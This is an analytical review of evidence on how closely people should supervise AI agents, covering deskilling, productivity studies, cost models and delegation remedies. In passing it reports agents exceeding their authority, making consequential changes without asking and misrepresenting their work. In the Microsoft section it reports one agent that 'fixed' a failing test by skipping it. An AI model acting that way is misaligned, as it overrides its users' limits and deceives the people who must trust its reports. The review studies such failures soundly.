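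The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss, because the figures for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall to about 23%. Most of the doctors used the AI for only about 100 to 300 examinations. In both countries, the doctor still did the whole examination. Someone who delegates a task entirely gets much less practice than that, so these studies can't show what happens to their skills.

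Experiments on learning provide firmer evidence, because researchers randomly decided who could use AI. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin gave a coding task to 52 software engineers, some of whom could use an AI assistant. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. The engineers were working with unfamiliar programming tools, so the experiment measured a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one. Failing to learn may matter most for junior staff, who are supposed to become reviewers later.

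In randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse immediately after losing access to it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which summarises these results, warns that they don't establish lasting skill loss.

How people use AI seems to matter more for their skills than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with optional AI help and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, but their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked. This is only an association, since people who struggled with the puzzles may have asked for more help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also argues that skill loss depends on how people use an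 assistant, and suggests designing tools that help them notice when they are practicing too little.

If reasoning independently preserves skill, approving an agent's steps is a poor way to stay in practice. An analyst could instead write one market report in five by hand and delegate the other four. On the earlier figures, assuming an undetected error loses her 10 hours, this would take an average of about 25 minutes more per report than delegating them all with a final check. Supervising every step of every report would take 101 minutes more per report. The risk of losing skills is therefore a good reason to do some of the work by hand, but a weak reason to supervise an agent closely.

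### Have newer models made caution outdated?

Much of the evidence for caution comes from models that developers have since improved on. In the Reddit data, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of reported failures in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. The drop is encouraging but hard to interpret, because one kind of complaint can shrink as a share when another grows. Complaints about agents that wasted resources or didn't stop at the right time became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest users were giving agents larger tasks as the agents got better at following instructions.

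In tests on realistic work, AI agents have improved quickly from a low starting point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, so it still failed on more than five projects in six, though newer models may do better.

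AI models are also improving at work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is far from enough to justify leaving them unsupervised on such work.

An agent's average performance is a poor guide to how closely to watch it on a particular task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents fail most complex coding tasks on inference software but succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. A researcher who supervises both kinds of work equally closely is probably either wasting time on the training runs or taking risks with the inference code.

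Most of the objections don't apply to many everyday tasks. If the analyst asks an agent to turn a familiar spreadsheet into 12 charts, she can check in a few minutes whether the bars match the numbers. A wrong chart does no harm before she sees it, and she can throw it away. She loses some practice at drawing charts, but probably doesn't need it to recognise a bad one. Watching the agent draw them would be under-delegation even if it got a quarter of them wrong.

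### What close watching can miss

Step-by-step supervision helps prevent serious mistakes only if the person can recognise them. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one novice kept reading the agent's output despite admitting that she couldn't "really pick out issues". Another tried to read it line by line. Both scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%. Reading the output may have made them feel in control without enabling them to correct much.

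Having agents do the checking didn't solve the problem either. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether its model met all the requirements. Both participants finished the whole task without noticing the label leakage.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors that were apparent from the text alone, and 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a particular tool. Nobody noticed that the analysis reported a correlation of practically zero but explained what a negative correlation would mean. Catching that error required comparing the text with the numbers.

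Catching such errors takes the right question more than constant attention. Someone could have exposed the leakage in a few minutes by asking which data the agent had used to decide who had left, and whether it had used the same data to predict departures. But they would have needed to know that label leakage exists. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided it were data scientists.

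Step-by-step approval is much better suited to actions that could do harm, such as deleting a database, emailing a client or switching off a security control. The user can refuse the action before any harm is done, whereas a final check would come too late. Several of the failures that Mittal's participants considered severe and hard to notice are of this kind, including making consequential changes without asking.

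Users seem to adapt their supervision to the way an agent failed. Participants tended to say they would restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and check its work by hand after it misrepresented something. One user whose agent had changed too much made a habit of reviewing the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. This let the user supervise the result closely without watching the agent work.

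### Conditions for a short leash

Approving an agent's actions in advance makes sense when they could do serious harm that a final check couldn't undo, and when the approver can tell harmful actions from safe ones. Often only a few actions need approval.

Suppose an agent runs 300 commands to tidy a customer database. Five of them could delete records, and there is a 0.5% chance that one of the five deletes records the company needs. Restoring them would take 200 hours, so the average loss is 60 minutes. Approving all 300 commands at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, which is longer than the average loss. Spending two minutes on each of the five dangerous commands would take 10 minutes and could prevent the same harm. Approving everything is easier to justify when nobody can tell in advance which commands are dangerous, or when the possible harm is much greater.

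Close supervision can also make sense at first when an agent has no track record on a type of task. The user learns where the agent makes mistakes, and can then supervise it less if it does well.

Step-by-step supervision is hard to justify when the user can undo the agent's actions and catch most mistakes with a test or a quick look at the result. The same is true once the agent has done similar work many times and careful checks have found few errors. When the model or task changes, the user has reason to supervise closely again for a while.

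Close supervision offers little protection if the user can't judge the agent's steps. That may not matter for a low-stakes task, but for a high-stakes one the user needs help from someone who can judge the work. Without that help, the user should probably not give the task to an agent.

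## How much value is lost by delegating too little?

The value lost to under-delegation is the difference between what people achieve now and what they would achieve with the same work and models if they delegated better. Nobody observes the second amount, and a gap in usage can't measure the loss, because some people have less work that suits an agent.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents for professional work, lists three things a fair comparison would have to measure: whether the finished work meets the agreed requirements, whether someone can use it (to make a decision at a meeting, for example), and the total effort, including specifying, supervising, correcting and integrating the work as well as computing. Most published estimates cover only one of these.

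### A team with 20 tasks a week

Suppose the analyst's team at the appliance maker has 20 tasks a week like the heat pump report, and an undetected error in any of them wastes 10 hours. The team supervises its agent step by step, which takes 218 minutes per task on average. If it checked only the finished work, the average would fall to 117 minutes, saving the team about 34 hours a week, most of one person's working time.

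That assumes a final check misses errors in 2% of tasks. If the true rate is 6%, the average rises to 141 minutes and the weekly saving falls to about 26 hours. Tripling the error rate removes less than a quarter of the benefit because each error adds little time.

| Arrangement | Minutes per task if an undetected error costs 10 hours | If it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 240 |
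| Step-by-step supervision | 218 | 245 |
| Final check, 2% undetected errors | 117 | 225 |
| Final check, 6% undetected errors | 141 | 465 |

When an error loses 100 hours, the same 6% error rate makes delegation with a final check take almost twice as long, on average, as working by hand. A manager who heard about the 34 hours and delegated every task with a final check could lose nearly all of the gain. If five of the 20 tasks were high-stakes, the team would, at that error rate, save about 19 hours a week on the other 15 and lose about 18 on those five. The loss would also be easy to overlook at first, because it would come as one 100-hour mistake about every three weeks.

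A team that always supervises an agent step by step has no record of what a final check would miss, so it can't calculate how much value it loses by delegating too little without trying to check only at the end.

### Anthropic's productivity projection

In its Economic Index for January 2026, Anthropic (2026) projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from a million conversations in November 2025, how long each task would take a person with and without AI. A task that falls from an hour to ten minutes has a sixfold speedup. Anthropic took the logarithm of each speedup, weighted it by the task's share of wages, added up the results and spread the total over ten years.

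Anthropic then multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate on that task and allowed for the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom.

| Assumption | Based on Claude's chat app | Based on other companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 |
| Gains discounted for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
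| Other parts of the job also limit the gain | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even one extra percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s. But discounting by the success rate assumes that failed tasks save no time, whereas under the decision rule they lose time. The projection also depends heavily on Anthropic's decision to count only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in its sample, a threshold it chose because the result matched an earlier estimate. Lowering the threshold to 15 would have raised the figure to roughly 5 points.

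The projection estimates what would happen if people's existing ways of using Claude, which already include a lot of close supervision, spread through the economy. Anthropic didn't estimate the further gain from handing over more of the same work, which would be the loss from under-delegation. Anthropic also sells Claude, and Claude itself supplied the figures for both time savings and success rates.

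The same Index suggests that staying involved can be worthwhile. When other companies' software sent Claude a single request, its success rate fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, dropping below 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat app, where people could correct Claude along the way, success declined much more slowly, and Anthropic's trend line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a hard task into manageable steps. This isn't a controlled comparison, because people choose which tasks to bring to each product, but some of the turns that look like excessive supervision may be why the work succeeds.

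### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Time savings leave out work that people wouldn't otherwise have attempted. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to classify open-ended answers from 80,508 Claude users. Among those who mentioned an effect on productivity, 48% described a wider scope of work and 40% described greater speed. The decision rule can handle the case of an accountant who had built a tool that cut a two-hour financing task to 15 minutes, but not that of a delivery driver who was using Claude to start an online shop, because the driver had no realistic way to do that work by hand for comparison.

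Anthropic's own staff also reported that some of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. Counting only saved minutes leaves out the value of such work, so it could understate the loss from under-delegation. But valuing the work by the time a person would have needed can exaggerate the gain. If the appliance maker could have had an analyst write a report on the Portuguese market in 240 minutes and never asked for one, the report was probably worth less to the company than 240 minutes of the analyst's time.

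The survey doesn't establish how large these gains are. Respondents had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part, and 42% didn't clearly indicate whether AI had affected their productivity. On a scale where 2 means no change, the average rating was 5.1 out of 7, which Anthropic labels "substantially more productive".

Only about a quarter of respondents said who benefited from their extra productivity. Most of these said they benefited themselves, through faster tasks, wider scope or free time, and 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. Gains that workers keep may never appear in a company's financial records. Users with employer-paid accounts might have answered differently.

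### Power users and typical users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure unused potential by comparing the company's heaviest users with ordinary ones. It counts reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, people at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

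A sevenfold gap between the 95th percentile and the middle would exist even if everyone delegated perfectly, as long as some people had much more work for AI than others. The gap also measures how much computing people use rather than how much they delegate. Someone who asks 50 hard questions and acts on every answer themselves uses many reasoning tokens but delegates nothing. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It notes that workers who use more advanced features report saving more time, but they may also have jobs where those features are more useful.

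Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, used the sevenfold figure to argue that organisations get too little out of AI, describing it as seven times "the amount of intelligence". OpenAI earns more when people use more of its computing, and *Ending the Capability Overhang* also promotes the company's programme for governments. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet have a clear market. On that view, many people use ChatGPT lightly because they can't think of much to do with it on an average day, so they lose very little by not using it more.

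The gap between companies is growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top 10% produced 8.3 times as much AI-generated text per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI re-ranks the firms by this measure each month, so the companies in the top group can change. Agents also generate far more text than chatbots, even when they get stuck, so an agent that runs all night without making progress would still raise its firm's ranking.

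Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that on one day in June 2026, 81% of its power users had agents that passed work to other agents, compared with 15% of users with mid-range usage. Cursor defines power users by how much text their agents process. Running several agents increases that amount, so part of the difference follows from the definition.

### Comparing tools that leave more to the agent

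A better way to estimate the loss is to compare results when people hand over different amounts of similar work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) matched nearly identical tasks that people had given to two Perplexity products, a search assistant and an autonomous agent. The agent did much more of the work, shortened completion times and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. As PPC Land points out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity and the data are the company's own. The study also compares an agent with a much less capable tool, so it doesn't show what a team that already has an agent would gain by watching it less.

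One small experiment, reported in *HiLSVA* (2026), did vary the autonomy of a single agent, which participants used for scientific visualisation in three modes. Task times didn't differ significantly between the modes (p = 0.078), although the difference between two of them was large enough that a bigger sample might have confirmed it. When participants could choose a mode for the last task, seven chose full autonomy and five kept more control.

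*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an agent for scientific research with seven levels of human intervention. It argues that the best level lies between full automation and approval of every step, and recommends involving people in a few important decisions, such as choosing a hypothesis or reviewing the design of an experiment. If that is right, comparing step-by-step supervision with no supervision would misestimate the loss, because neither is the best arrangement.

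*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone until they finish it. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, so that the comparison group wouldn't be full of people privately using the same tools.

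Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and then autonomous agents brought it to 180%. So developers with all three tools made roughly 15% more commits than they would have with the first two. This is the closest available estimate of what handing over whole tasks adds, but it's rough because the interactive group includes both people who approve every action and people who approve none.

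With all three tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. Autocomplete accounts for about 10 percentage points of that increase and interactive agents for about 20, so autonomous agents account for almost none of it. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

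The study ends in December 2025, before the much stronger agents of 2026, and relatively few developers had made enough releases to be included in that part of the analysis. Developers also chose when to adopt a tool, and may have done so when they were about to be busy, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it was. Adopting Docker, a programming tool without AI, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, not far below the 34% that autonomous agents added to developers' original output. Docker may have made people more productive too, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on this bias. The authors are academics, but some of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

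LeadDev reports a more favourable result from a University of Chicago study of 24 organisations using Cursor. Those that made its agent the default merged 39% more proposed changes into their shared code, with no rise in the share they later had to fix or reverse. That suggests the extra changes weren't careless, but merging a change doesn't mean anyone uses the resulting product.

### Returns for whole companies

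McKinsey's annual AI survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference between individual gains and company results. It surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. Over that year, the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%.

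The benefits may have grown even though the 37% figure stayed flat, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. However, the share reporting a "significant" benefit, worth at least 5% of profit, also stayed flat at about 6%. Profit can also understate real gains, since companies that all become faster may have to pass the savings on to customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found positive gains in labour productivity that varied by sector.

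Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would not establish how much value is lost by delegating too little. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that US public companies with OpenAI's enterprise product were larger and more valuable than others, and spent more on research, so their profits would probably have differed from other companies' even without AI. All of the paper's authors work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors.

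### Why saved time may not become profit

Under-delegation is only one possible reason why companies might see little of the time that individuals save. Another is that many companies have added AI without changing the jobs or processes around it. In a Deloitte study that Mousicos (2026) describes in *Study: Companies Haven't Redesigned Jobs Around AI Yet*, 84% of companies hadn't redesigned jobs to suit AI. If the appliance maker sets production once a month, it gains nothing from getting a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

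In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the companies with the highest returns had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The high-return group had only 92 respondents, and successful companies may find it easier to pay for a redesign. McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have a commercial interest in attributing higher returns to redesign.

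Redesign takes time and money. McKinsey compares AI with electricity, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. Factories first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came later, when small motors let managers rearrange the machines around the work. Agents may need similar investments, such as connections to company data and tests that make their work easier to check.

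Differences in use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fit this account. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own staff got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who also work for OpenAI or had contracts with it, argue that these shares would be closer if use depended only on the models' capability. They point to differences in access to files, management expectations, skills and review processes. People who use Codex less may therefore be delegating sensibly given the access, skills and processes they have. If so, their companies lose value by not investing in these things, and telling staff to trust agents more would recover little of it.

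Review can also become a bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data that Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, collected on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but reviews took 91% longer, and their organisations didn't deliver software measurably faster or more reliably. Chen and Stratton found much the same when companies adopted coding agents.

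*Queue &amp; AI* (2026) examines how speeding up individual tasks can slow a whole workflow when those tasks compete for the same people's attention. Suppose every report from the analyst's team goes to one manager, who can review an average of 25 a week. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, a report spends an average of 1/(25 − *n*) weeks with the manager when *n* arrive each week. At 20 reports a week, the average is one working day. If the team uses about eight of its 34 saved hours to produce four more reports a week, the average rises to a working week.

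Finally, people may save time without producing more. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) in which workers got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. Companies don't seem to be using the saved time to cut staff either. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The team's 34 hours would be split into 20 separate gaps of about 100 minutes, which people could easily fill by working more carefully, doing other duties or leaving earlier.

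### How much of the shortfall is due to under-delegation?

We can't attribute any of the flat 37% to under-delegation on this evidence, because the survey didn't measure how closely people supervise agents or whether that supervision was worthwhile. The GitHub results suggest that more autonomy alone would have added little finished software in 2025. They don't rule out a larger effect now, or in work that only the person who delegated it has to review.

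The explanations also overlap. If a company makes two people read every change to its code, even those an automatic test could clear, its review queue is partly a result of under-delegation. The company sets that rule, so a developer who stops watching the agent's every step will only lengthen the queue.

Multiplying the team's 34 hours by the number of professionals also wouldn't give a valid estimate of the national loss. The model by Huang and colleagues implies that even when everyone delegates rationally, AI can improve the work of people who check well while lowering the quality of other people's. The loss depends just as much on the share of tasks that are suitable. If only five of the team's 20 tasks were low-stakes and easy to check, the team could recover about eight hours a week.

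The team could estimate its own loss by giving a random half of its low-stakes tasks a final check and having someone examine all the results closely afterwards. After ten weeks, 100 tasks would have had a final check, and the team should expect two undetected errors among them if the rate is 2% and six if it is 6%. That is barely enough to tell the two rates apart, but a final check is the better choice for low-stakes tasks at either rate. For high-stakes tasks, the choice between delegating and working by hand depends on which rate is right, and the team would need far more than ten weeks of evidence to find out.

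## What leads people to delegate more, and with what results?

An employer could probably get its analysts to delegate more within a week by halving the time they have for their work. They would hand over some work they should already have been delegating, and some they should have kept or checked more carefully. A remedy for under-delegation has to improve people's choices about what to delegate and how to check it, and a rise in delegation alone doesn't show that those choices have improved.

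### Does experience teach people to delegate?

If people delegate too little because they misjudge what AI can do, practice should help. In its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, and 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

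In the March data, long-standing users had better results but delegated less. They were more likely to go back and forth with Claude and much less likely to give it a task with little further input, the opposite of what Anthropic had suggested a year before. In Claude Code, however, experienced users turned on full auto-approval more often than newcomers did, so experience doesn't seem to push people in one direction.

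Experience may not have caused the better results, because people who do badly are more likely to leave. Suppose half of new users succeed in 55% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 75%, and nobody improves. New users average 65%. If 30% of the weaker half and 70% of the stronger half are still using Claude after six months, the remaining users average 69%. This 4-point gap involves no learning, and comparing people on the same tasks wouldn't remove it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early adopters may also have been more technical from the start. Following the same people from their first week would help separate these explanations.

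### What experts get from each instruction

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at how well people know the task, rather than how long they have used the tool. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

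Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case the script gets wrong. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of that gap came from other differences between users and their work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model and other factors, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top.

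Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people whom Claude rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, and everyone else did so in 5–7%. So people who know the subject seem to delegate more and get better results. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which suggests that an employer could give coding agents to staff with a working knowledge of the problem, even if they can't program.

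The measure of success could miss flawed work, however. Claude counted a session as verified if it judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change or the user's explicit approval. The flawed models that went unnoticed in the study by Ma and colleagues could easily have met that standard. A count of completed sessions, on the other hand, would treat the experts' careful but unfinished work as failure. Claude also judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

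### A small amount of control

Changing how much control people keep over a machine's output can take a company an afternoon, while expertise takes years to acquire. Such a change could help people delegate more if they supervise closely because they like being in charge or because a machine's errors put them off.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a standardised maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first experiment, with 288 participants, some had to choose between using all of the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own, and 32% of them chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 points, 76% chose it.

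The amount of control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a second experiment, with 816 participants, 47% chose to use a model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share was 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 points, and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10 points. Allowing small adjustments also made people more willing to use another person's predictions, so the effect isn't limited to machines.

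People who could adjust the model also made better predictions, because they used it more and it was more accurate than they were. In a third experiment, participants learned how they had done in one round and then chose a method for the next.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
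| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but unlimited control clearly made the predictions worse. Having some control may also have made people more willing to give it up. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. But the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their own predictions were.

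This is the best evidence that a remedy can make people delegate both more and better, but it comes from a simple forecasting task, and none of the experiments tested professional forecasters. All the participants knew the model's average error, but an analyst rarely knows an agent's. The analyst may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a subsidy for heat pumps is about to end. In that case, a tight limit on her changes would make the report worse.

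### Check-ins at important decisions

Wharton Human-AI Research similarly advises companies that agents should check in at meaningful decision points, because full autonomy makes people uncomfortable and constant interruptions defeat the purpose of delegating. An agent writing the heat pump report might ask how to handle countries with patchy data, but not whether to open a spreadsheet. *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026), which the group wrote with Science Says, adds that an agent should show people where they can edit, pause, stop or reverse its actions.

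The Blueprint's figures measure adoption rather than the quality of delegation. For example, it reports that creating a sense of ownership, perhaps by naming the agent, can raise adoption by up to 20%, but naming an agent doesn't make the growth rates it produces more accurate.

Some of the Blueprint's advice could lead to over-delegation. It suggests encouraging people to use an agent by pointing to their full inboxes and upcoming deadlines, but deadline pressure also led one software practitioner to almost give up reviewing. It recommends precise numbers over rounded ones because precise numbers make an agent seem more trustworthy. However, a growth rate of 11.7% looks more careful than 12% whether or not it is right. The advice to state clearly where an agent fails is better, because that helps people decide which tasks to keep for themselves.

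People may also have less influence at a check-in than they think. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and make a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had no clear separate effect, but its preferences on the four analysis decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. More than half of the participants still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

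Both options were defensible, so the specialists weren't wrong to follow the agent, and the trial doesn't show how often they would have accepted a bad option. But it suggests that a check-in can satisfy people's wish for control without adding much of their judgment. Writing down their own answer before seeing the agent's might help. It could also bring back under-delegation, because the students who judged slides of camouflaged soldiers this way went on to rely on the machine too little.

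### Work that an agent can check itself

People also supervise closely because checking a finished result takes too long. In software, tests do some of that checking. An agent can run them, see which fail and try again with nobody watching. Microsoft argues that this allowed developers to move from editing an AI's drafts to handing over whole tasks, and that delegation stalls without it. Lawyers, accountants and marketers would have to build an equivalent by defining good work in a way an agent can measure.

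Tests for a budget could confirm that the totals add up, that last year's figures match the accounts and that no department exceeds its limit. Tests for a contract could confirm that every cross-reference points to an existing clause, that each defined term has only one definition and that the payment dates match what the parties agreed. The tests wouldn't show that the sales forecast behind the budget is too optimistic, or that a clause would fail the client in a dispute. A person would still have to judge those things, but could stop checking for errors such as wrong dates.

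The tests are worth building if people use them often enough. Suppose tests for the analyst's market reports cut the final check from 40 minutes to 20 and halve the chance of an undetected error, from 2% to 1%. If an error wastes 10 hours, the average total time for delegating a report falls from 117 minutes to 91. If it wastes 100 hours, the average falls from 225 minutes to 145. If the tests took eight hours to build, they would save that much time after 19 reports in the first case and six in the second.

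Microsoft's argument rests on the history of one field, and the company sells coding agents. Developers can also undo mistakes more easily than lawyers can, so tests may not be the main reason delegation spread in software first. Tests also don't remove the need for review. One agent in the Reddit posts "fixed" a failing test by skipping it, so a person should control which tests the agent has to pass.

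Microsoft underrates the stakes when it says that the right way to work with an agent depends less on a task's importance than on how clearly someone can define it. If the final check leaves a 6% chance of an undetected error, the heat pump report is worth delegating when an error wastes 10 hours but not when it wastes 100, though the task is equally well defined in both cases.

### Matching authority to the task

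The Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev and colleagues allows delegation only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until the available checks can verify each part.

An agent's authority depends on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and its track record. It can have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it gets access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Checking the result is enough for many tasks, but long or critical ones also need monitoring along the way.

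Applied to the heat pump report, the proposal might lead to this arrangement:

| Part of the report | Check | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sales figures | Software compares each figure with its source | Works alone, but can't change the sources |
| Calculating growth rates | A spreadsheet recalculates them | Works alone |
| Handling countries with patchy data | The analyst compares the options | Proposes an option and waits |
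| Writing the text | The analyst reads the draft | Works alone, but can't send the report |
| Deciding how many heat pumps to build | No quick check | None; a person decides |

The analyst would answer one question, rather than approve 40 actions, while the agent works. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-stakes work proceed without interruption and ask for a written justification or manual intervention only when something is uncertain or unexpected. They warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking.

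This design is untested, and much of it concerns networks of agents that hire one another. If a task is split into five, the short briefs may take longer to write than a single one, and every part can pass its check while the whole report answers the wrong question. Applied strictly, the condition would also cause under-delegation. It would rule out delegating a blog post, because nobody can verify precisely that one is engaging, even though a dull first draft wastes only a few minutes. The proposal does, however, exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from the full procedure.

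### Training

Tomašev and colleagues also want people to be trained to communicate with agents, evaluate their abilities and recognise their failures. If this training works, it would address mistaken beliefs about AI.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two kinds of guidance on 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, which they used as an assistant rather than an agent. In the first exercise, pairs wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked, while the rest had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript.

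Under the required procedure, the AI did more of the writing and the results were worse. Pairs who had to follow it averaged 10.7 out of 22 for quality, compared with 15.6 for the others, and only 71 of 97 produced a plan, compared with 93 of 97. Part of the reason was that many pairs couldn't manage to meet. The pairs following the procedure also worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning, and the AI that graded the plans favoured longer ones. Farach and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap and that afternoon tiredness is unlikely to explain the rest. The experiment is a reason for caution about imposing one way of working with AI on everyone, though it doesn't show that the extra delegation caused the worse results.

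In the second exercise, employees worked alone after a training session. One group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and the other learned about its features. The thought-partner group scored slightly higher (18.1 against 17.3 out of 20), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). A larger share of that group got full marks (77% against 62%), though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing that most scores were at the maximum. Over half of the thought-partner group also never submitted anything.

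Training people to get more involved could also backfire. HR Dive reports on a field study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin, in which junior employees with nearly identical knowledge and skills got very different results from AI. The strongest performers directed the AI and judged its work instead of simply delegating to it. The weakest also intervened, but their criticism didn't make the results better than what the AI produced alone, and they often chased irrelevant issues or steered it the wrong way. Until they learned what to look for, some of them might have done better by intervening less.

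### Managers' example and new roles

Training is unlikely to persuade an analyst to delegate if she expects to be blamed for an agent's mistakes. In Microsoft's survey, 65% of AI users feared falling behind if they didn't adapt quickly, but only 13% said they were rewarded for reinventing their work when doing so didn't produce immediate results. A manager who openly delegates her own reports to an agent, and treats its errors as she would a junior colleague's, might reduce that fear. The hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues offers some indirect support, since managers who often used AI were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. But those managers already used AI often, and the experiment didn't test the effect of setting an example.

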